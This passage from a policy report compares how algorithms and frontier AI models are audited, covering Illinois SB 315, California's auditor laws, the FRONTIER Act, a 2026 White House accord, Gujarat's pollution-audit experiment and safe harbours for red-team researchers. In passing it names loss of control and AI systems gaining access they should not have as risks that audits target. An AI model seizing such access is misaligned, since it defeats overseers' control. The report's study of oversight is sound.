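Every signatory to the code must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. None of these covers a chatbot giving worse answers to some groups of people.

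The AI Act covers accuracy in its rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, welfare, credit and policing. The developer of such a system must state its accuracy and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. Outsiders struggled to obtain similar figures in Rotterdam and New York. However, most developers of these systems may check their own compliance, and only some biometric systems need an outside assessor. The 2026 amendments also postponed the duties to December 2027, so as of December 2026 the EU has no general requirement to measure a hiring or welfare algorithm's error rates by group.

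### Illinois: a yearly audit of the developer's own plan

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that California and New York already had safety and reporting laws for large AI developers, but that Illinois was the first state to require an outside audit.

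The audit duty covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it has complied. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. This definition does not cover wrongful rejections of job applicants, even if a model makes a million of them.

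The plan has to cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous and how it protects the model from theft. The law does not set the level of danger at which a developer must act. One company could promise to stop a release if a model gives novices any significant help with a biological weapon, and another could promise only to have a committee review the results. Both can pass an audit if they keep their promises. The company with the more demanding plan is more likely to fail because it has more to comply with.

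Auditors must get "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. This is outside-the-box access. The list is open-ended, but the text does not mention running the model or interviewing staff. The developer can make auditors read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes. At OpenAI, METR checked one large set of records against another, which would be hard to do without notes.

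The developer must publish the report, with a summary, within 30 days. It may remove trade secrets and security details if it describes the kind of information removed and explains why. State officials also get the redacted version, so, unlike regulators under the DSA, they may be unable to tell whether the redactions were justified.

The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of that revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue.

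### California and Virginia: rules for auditors

California's governor approved two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate auditors but do not require anyone to hire them. The first creates a public register of auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, only those on the register may sell or conduct a "covered" audit, meaning one that assesses the internal controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. On a plain reading, this would not include a study like "Gender Shades", in which researchers test products on their own initiative.

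Registered auditors may not assess their own work or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, had a major role at the company in the subject being audited. Their staff may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft would have stopped auditors from taking such a job for a year afterwards, but the final law does not. State-licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead.

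The law gives auditors no right of access, but their report must describe any important gaps in the evidence or access they had. This would help outsiders recognise a weak audit if they could read the report, but the law only requires auditors to give it to the company and does not require them to publish it.

The second law, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to decide by 2028 how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organisation", one with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. A California State Senate press release describes the framework as voluntary, and the law's text states that no developer has to use such an organisation. An audit could still help a developer in a lawsuit over harm, where it counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence.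 A California State Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier version with a new state commission and two levels of standards, both of which have since been dropped.

Virginia has only ordered a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), known as HB 797, gave a legislative commission until 1 November 2026 to consider a framework for independent verification organisations. The governor approved it on 8 April, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). The state budgeted $25,000 for the work, as the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) shows.

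HB 797 requires the commission to study licensing only if it first decides to recommend a framework. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supports such laws, overstated this requirement in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, where it wrote that the bill directed the commission to recommend licensing legislation.

### The FRONTIER Act: judging whether the plan is good enough

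The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would add a second kind of evaluation. Three Republican and three Democratic sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's bill tracker, *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

Large developers would need a yearly audit similar to the one in Illinois, but auditors would have broader access, expressly including staff and systems. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also have to hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The evaluator would judge whether the developer's plan and safeguards are adequate, so following a weak plan would no longer be enough to pass.

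Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. If an evaluator multiplied probability by damage, a model with $10 billion in expected benefits could pass with almost a 10% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, which few people would find acceptable. The test also requires an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, which no current evaluation can provide with much confidence.

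Several other clauses address problems that arose when evaluators worked by agreement:

- The evaluator would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not soften it first.
- Security restrictions on the evaluator would have to be narrow, and the report would have to describe any serious limits on access.
- If federal or state officials thought a cut in the public version went too far, the Commerce Department could read the full text and rule on it.
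- An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend use of the model.

The evaluator would lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately safe, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored the advice. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue the evaluator only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Few firms might accept the work without this protection, since one lawsuit could bankrupt them. But the main incentive for evaluators to be careful would then be the threat of losing their licence, which depends on the government's willingness to revoke it.

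### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord that includes internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The commitments also include protection against AI systems gaining access they should not have, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

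The signatories agreed to have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether their controls work, and to have an independent board committee oversee the findings. But Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to make these assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both comply with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined. Even New York's hiring law bars auditors with a financial stake in the employer.

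Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is unlikely to free a company from the audit that Illinois law requires, because a developer can satisfy that law by following a federal one only if the federal rules require an equivalent audit.

### What each audit would measure

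| Measure | Who must be evaluated | Against what | Evaluator's access | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 37 | Platforms with 45 million monthly EU users | The Act's duties, including effective action on risks | Relevant data, premises, answers to questions | Report with confidential parts removed |
| EU code of practice | Companies that signed it | Systemic risks from the model | The model, including a version with few safeguards | Summary, where needed |
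| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with revenue above $500 million | The law's requirements and the developer's own plan | Materials reasonably necessary | Redacted report and summary |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Controls needed to comply with state law | No legal right | Nothing required |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Large developers | The developer's own plan | Materials, records, staff, systems | Redacted report and summary |
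| FRONTIER Act, licensed evaluation | Very large developers | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | The same, in unredacted form | Redacted report, with cuts open to challenge |

None of the American measures in the table would require an auditor to report a false positive rate, a false negative rate or a difference between groups. The definition in California's AB 1405 is not limited to catastrophic risks, so it could cover audits of ordinary hiring or lending systems if another state law required controls on those systems. But the audits would assess the controls, so an auditor could confirm that a bank tests its model for bias every quarter without reporting the results.

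Auditing a plan is still useful. In Rotterdam, such an audit might have revealed that the city had not used its bias check, though it would not have shown how many people the welfare model wrongly flagged.

### Cost, scarce auditors and unsettled standards

Desai warns that an expensive assurance process could exclude small developers, but the laws largely avoid this by exempting them. For a company just above the Illinois threshold, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of annual revenue. California's system may be harder on small auditors. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports a state estimate that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. The final law lets the agency recover its reasonable costs through registration fees. If the costs were similar and 50 auditors registered, each might pay $100,000 to $200,000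 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that much more easily than a university group or a small non-profit.

High fees would also worsen the shortage of people able to do the work. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that Illinois left roughly a year and a half to build up expertise before its audits begin. The FRONTIER Act would require audits of every very large developer starting a year after the government licensed the first evaluator with room for a client, even if that evaluator could take only one. It would also have Congress's auditors report on the market every year. The European code instead excuses a company that cannot find an evaluator, which gives companies less reason to help train evaluators.

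Accounting firms could fill part of the gap. Desai describes a new service that combines a standard examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. Desai also argues that many audits will need both accountants and technical evaluators, because neither group is automatically qualified to assess every aspect of an AI system.

The hardest objection to these laws to answer is that nobody yet knows how to do the evaluations well. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group that sees value in outside assessment, says in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors intend, and that there is little agreement on the main risks. A law that prescribed a method now might require companies to keep using a poor one.

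California and Virginia put the study of standards first. The FRONTIER Act would let evaluators propose their own methods, and the government would revoke a licence if those methods became obsolete. Illinois mostly avoids the question of which tests are good, because an auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised without judging their quality.

That makes the Illinois audit practical but easy to misread. The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to the accounting firms that check company finances, and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. But financial auditors apply accounting rules that the audited company did not write. Readers who see that an AI developer passed its audit may think the model is safe, when the auditor may have found only that the developer did what it said it would do.

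The objection is much weaker when applied to measuring everyday errors. The tests of face recognition and sepsis models used established statistics. Where suitable records exist, a legislature could now require similar tests of systems that already score defendants, patients and benefit claimants.

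## How the institutional arrangements compare

The cases differ in who controls each stage of an evaluation, from choosing the evaluator to publishing the result.

| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who holds the test data | Access | Who decides on publication | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition: Gender Shades | The researchers themselves | Researchers or their employers | Researchers | Black-box, as a customer | Researchers | Nothing required |
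| Face recognition: NIST | The government | Taxpayers | NIST | Black-box, with similarity scores | NIST | A low public ranking |
| Police face search in the UK | Home Office | Home Office | The laboratory and the police | Black-box, with similarity scores | Home Office | Home Office and police decide |
| Court risk scores: ProPublica | The journalists themselves | The newsroom | Public records offices | Past scores only | The newsroom | Nothing required |
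| Hospital algorithms: Michigan | Researchers at the hospital | Not the developer | The hospital | Scores and patient records | Researchers | Each hospital decides |
| Welfare fraud scoring: Rotterdam | The journalists themselves | The newsrooms | The city | Model and training data, but no outcomes | The newsrooms | Nothing required |
| Hiring tools in New York City | The employer | The employer | Employer or vendor | Whatever they supply | The employer, which must publish to use the tool | Nothing under this law |
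| Frontier language models: the OpenAI incident | OpenAI | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models | OpenAI | Selected records, staff, one model | The evaluators, after OpenAI's cuts | Nothing required |
| EU platform audits | The platform | The platform | The platform | Legal right to data, premises and answers | The platform, which must publish | A written response, and possible fines |
| Illinois AI audits, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | The developer | Materials "reasonably necessary" | The developer, which must publish | Possible fines |

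Uninvited evaluators could publish what they liked, but had only the access they could find. The evaluators whom OpenAI invited saw confidential records, and the company then cut their text. A developer can offer access in exchange for control over what is published, while uninvited evaluators have little to offer in return for access. Evaluators have also obtained access without giving up that control. NIST gets working software because developers want a public ranking, Rotterdam released its model after freedom-of-information requests, and auditors of European platforms have a legal right to the data.

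Whether anyone can calculate error rates depends mostly on who holds the test data. NIST, the National Physical Laboratory, ProPublica and the Michigan researchers had both the outputs and a record of the right answers. The evaluators in Rotterdam and New York had no such record. A company that holds all the data can also influence the result by choosing what to hand over, without changing the report itself.

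None of the arrangements in the table obliges anyone to stop using a system because its error rates are high or differ between groups. Changes came when a buyer, a city or the public objected, and they could object only if they had seen the results. Control over publication therefore matters more here than in a field where a failed inspection can close a factory.

### Evidence from older kinds of audit

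Raji and colleagues surveyed audit schemes in finance, health, environmental protection and other fields. Every scheme gave auditors some access to confidential information. Wherever the audited party picked and paid its auditor, the scheme required the auditor to have some form of accreditation. New York City's hiring law lets employers pick and pay their auditors but does not accredit the auditors. Raji and colleagues think an audit may be no different in practice from a company checking itself when the company chooses the auditor, the scope and the access, and the result has few consequences.

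Car owners who can choose an inspector choose lenient ones, and they tend not to return to an emissions testing station that fails their vehicle. Stations with more services to sell are also more likely to pass cars that break the emissions standard. However, one study found that selling other services made no difference to the quality of independent expert reports on takeovers.

Familiarity also makes auditors lenient. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, auditors were easier on sites they had inspected before. Rotating auditors might not improve audits, because a new auditor knows less about the company. That lack of knowledge would be a serious problem in frontier AI, where METR's researchers needed a second visit to OpenAI just to find out how incomplete their first set of transcripts was.

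Advance notice can distort an inspection too. In a study of 205 English hospitals, patients found the wards cleaner during inspection periods. An analysis of the accounting firm PwC's monitoring work found that the firm's auditors had missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the documents and interviews beforehand. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts had a similar weakness, whatever the company's intention.

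In most of these studies, researchers did not control how the auditors' circumstances differed, so other factors may explain part of the results. An experiment in India avoided this problem.

### The Gujarat pollution experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their certificate for a false report. Despite these rules, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000.

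Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010. They divided 473 plants at random. The 240 plants in the control group went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
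2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

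Near the end of the experiment the colleges made the same surprise checks at control plants. The researchers' estimates for all pollutants together were:

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants under the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the independent check | 56% | 62% |
| Gap (false reports of compliance) | 29 points | 5 points |

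Careless measurement would not explain the 29-point gap. Auditors in the control group reported 73% of their airborne-particle readings as just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it. Independent checks found only 19% of readings in that range and 59% above the limit.

The new system cut false reports by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting more honest auditors.

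About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary between plants) lower at plants under the new system than at control plants. The fall was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduced the difference to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, a research network to which all four researchers belong, gives the reduction as 28% for air and water pollutants. That suggests a more even improvement than the paper found, since the paper's result for air pollution was close to zero.

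The dirtiest plants responded most to accurate audits because they faced the greatest risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they could not say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years, for example if the checkers began to collude with the auditors. About 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit in a typical year.

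Gujarat adopted random assignment of environmental auditors across the state in 2015, using software so that neither officials nor auditors can influence the assignments, according to J-PAL. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that India's national audit rules of August 2025 also provide for random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in authority and transparency could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

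### What would carry over to algorithms

New York City's hiring audits most closely match Gujarat's pollution audits, because the client pays the auditor and the result is a number that someone else could recalculate. Rechecking would be easier in New York, because stored applicant records don't change from day to day as pollution does. The second auditor would also have to examine how the first one picked the records. Rechecking would also suit tests of face recognition and sepsis models.

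Frontier AI is a much worse fit for the Gujarat design. No instrument measures whether a developer's safety plan is adequate, so no formula can reward an auditor for accuracy. Random assignment also needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. Spot checks also deter best when each auditor does many audits. If each audit has a 20% chance of being rechecked, an auditor who does ten a year has an 89% chance of at least one recheck, compared with 20% for an auditor with a single large client. For work that takes a long time to learn, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year.

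Gujarat's auditors could measure what came out of a plant's chimney and pipes, and the regulator could penalize plants that exceeded legal limits. In New York, even a randomly assigned auditor would need the vendor's records, and a poor result would not oblige the employer to change anything, so honest audits might lead to few improvements.

### Complaints as a guide to what to audit

Many current proposals date from 2021 and 2022, when the field was small. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) identified 438 people at 189 organisations whose work was relevant to algorithm audits. Of the 152 who answered a survey, 56 had taken part in an audit, and only 11 described themselves as third-party auditors. Meredith Whittaker, who then led a research institute on AI, told the researchers that AI auditing "isn't really a thing at this point". The paper recommended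 mandatory independent audits, disclosure of the findings, notice to the people an algorithm affects, reporting of harms, a role in audits for the people most likely to be harmed, and possibly accreditation.

Raji had already combined several of these ideas in a plan that Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes. The plan consists of a national system for reporting harm, a board that certifies auditors, and access to companies' data through a regulator.

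Auditors would use the reports of harm to decide where to look first. Evidence from other fields gives this idea some support. Complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes did at later inspections, and reports to an American database of vaccine side effects have predicted real safety problems. But residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to report bad street conditions, so a city that relied on complaints would have sent its repair crews to other neighbourhoods.

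People often cannot tell that an algorithm has failed them. A patient may not know that a risk score did not select them for extra care, and a job applicant cannot tell from a single rejection that a tool rejects one group more often than another. Complaints are therefore a poor way to find unequal error rates, although they are a reasonable way to find dramatic errors, such as a false match that leads police to arrest the wrong man. A regulator could allow for this by choosing some of the systems it audits at random.

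### Certifying the auditors

The usual model for a certifying board is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to oversee the auditors of listed companies. Studies that Raji and colleagues cite found that its inspections drove weaker auditors out of the market, and that auditors it could inspect did better work than those it could not. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit for frontier AI. The government would approve its standards, and the board could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

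Gujarat's experience suggests that certification alone may do little. Its auditors were certified throughout, but their reports improved when someone repeated their measurements and the plants no longer chose or paid them. A board that only checked qualifications and kept a list would resemble Gujarat's system before the experiment. California's new register adds rules on conflicts of interest, but companies can still choose and pay their auditors.

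Strict entry rules could also do harm. Studies of accountants, dentists and teachers give little sign that tougher licensing improves quality, and there is good evidence that licensing reduces supply. Raji and colleagues therefore prefer accreditation by a professional body, open to journalists, law firms and public interest groups. There is better evidence for training. Food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, but a randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent.

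### Access through a regulator

Under Raji's plan, a regulator would use its legal powers to obtain data from a company and share them with a certified auditor, who would no longer need the company's voluntary cooperation. Stanford HAI reports that Raji proposed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for this role because it already had broad powers to demand information. The EU's procedure for researchers works on the same principle but applies only to the largest platforms and search engines.

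The plan needs a regulator with enough staff and no stake in the results. A 2022 bill in Congress would have given the FTC 75 new posts for its work on algorithms, which gives some idea of the shortage. An agency that buys or promotes a system should not decide who may examine it. The Home Office had this conflict of interest when it commissioned the tests of police face search while promoting its use.

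### Protection for researchers whom nobody invited

Certification would not help people like Buolamwini and Gebru, who tested products without asking the companies. Such testers may face legal threats. According to Raji and colleagues, Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers studying its advertising, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues describe a similar problem with generative AI in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). The leading companies' terms of service forbade users to bypass a model's safeguards, which safety testers often have to try. The researchers knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. Midjourney, which sells an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated whether the generator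 plagiarised existing images. The researchers withheld most other details to protect colleagues. Their evidence comes from people who went ahead with their research, so it can't show how many others gave up.

Under one proposal, companies would make two promises. In a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue testers who act in good faith and follow set rules, such as reporting a flaw promptly and keeping it confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company must not be the sole judge of good faith. In a technical safe harbour, it promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise testers' accounts, and to reinstate any it suspends by mistake. Universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance, as the University of Michigan has done for Meta's user data.

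Criminals might pose as researchers. The legal promise handles this risk fairly well because it protects only people who can later show that they followed the rules. The promise to protect researchers' accounts is harder to keep safe from abuse, because a company that sees a user trying to produce malware has to act before it knows the purpose, and waiting for proof could let an attack succeed. Advance vetting reduces the risk but favours people at established institutions. Neither promise protects anyone from criminal prosecution.

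The proposal has had a limited effect on companies. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety. But according to Stanford HAI's summary of the study, none of seven developers offered comprehensive protection. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA) backed an open letter asking companies to adopt the idea. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (June 2024) that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but had not yet done the same for AI safety research.

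In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a security company that runs programmes for reporting software flaws, offered its customers a standard safe harbour for AI. A company that adopts it agrees not to sue good-faith testers, exempts them from some of its terms of service and supports them if someone else sues. Adoption is voluntary, and the promise covers only systems the company owns or controls. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic generally controlled outside research more tightly. OpenAI selects the members of its testing network, some of whom may work as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic asks researchers to coordinate with it before they disclose a flaw.

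A safe harbour suits chatbots and other products that anyone can use. It would not have made most of the evaluations in the table easier, even if every company had adopted one. Members of the public cannot sign up to query COMPAS or a hospital's sepsis model, so they have no account that a company could suspend.

### Whether a weak audit is worse than none

A weak audit can do harm if it reassures people who should still be worried. The hiring software company pymetrics advertised a peer-reviewed "third-party audit" that it had funded and several of its employees had helped write. Costanza-Chock and colleagues report that many researchers objected in an open letter. A true result can also distract from a different problem. Clearview AI claimed that its face recognition was perfectly accurate across all demographic groups, but the main legal challenges concerned how it had collected people's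 photographs.

A weak audit may provide little information. In Gujarat, when auditors hired by the plants reported a reading as within the limit, they were right in at most 66% of cases. Simply assuming that every reading was within the limit would have been right 56% of the time. Under the new system, the corresponding figures were 92% and 62%. The old audits did not mislead the regulator, because it distrusted them and gave them only a cursory review. An outsider who read only the reports would have had no warning that they were unreliable.

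Defenders of audits reply that good standards and disclosure can prevent false assurance. Some evidence from financial audits supports this, as errors fell when Belgium made its standards more rule-based. But very detailed standards can also encourage auditors to tick boxes instead of using their judgement.

New York City's law sets audit standards and requires disclosure, with mixed results. Its rules on data are so loose that two audits reporting the same ratio may mean quite different things, but outside researchers could discover this because employers had to publish their audit results.

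Disclosure helps most when critics can use it, which requires details of where the data came from, how much was missing and what the auditor could not see. Brundage and colleagues would also have findings expire when the system changes enough to invalidate them. Raji and colleagues propose a register of all audit reports, at least in summary, so that companies cannot publish only the favorable ones. A register could still allow time for correction, as the PCAOB does by not publishing certain faults if an audit firm fixes them within 12 months.

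These measures do little for someone who sees only the word "audited" in an advertisement. Legislators could restrict the word to audits that meet a public standard. American food producers must similarly pass an audit against a federal standard to use the organic label.

### Deep access for a few, or shallow access for many

Developers cannot safely give deep access to everyone. Suppose each person who can copy a model has a one in a thousand chance of leaking it in a given year. With 20 such people, the chance of at least one leak is 2%, and with 1,000 it is 63%. Deep access also takes more staff time, which limits how many evaluators a developer can support.

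Having many testers helps, even if each tests only shallowly, because together they can try a wider variety of inputs. If a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, a team that tries 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing it. Fifty such teams have a more than 99% chance, provided they do not all try the same things. Longpre and colleagues list flaws that outsiders found in released models, including vulnerabilities related to languages with little training data. A small group of experts can share a blind spot. Raji and colleagues criticize NIST for running its regular face recognition tests for years and measuring demographic differences only after Gender Shades.

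Having more testers does not necessarily make testing more independent. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI institutes in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but no document shows that it ran the models. Adan and colleagues found that evaluators who designed a test but did not control the computing power, funding or model access it needed were at best partly independent. A developer could likewise advertise hundreds of outside testers while deciding what they may test and when their access ends.

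The best balance between the number of evaluators and the depth of their access depends on the question. Many evaluators with shallow access can measure error rates across groups if a regulator pays for good test data. A few evaluators need deep access to find out why error rates differ or which records a developer has left out.
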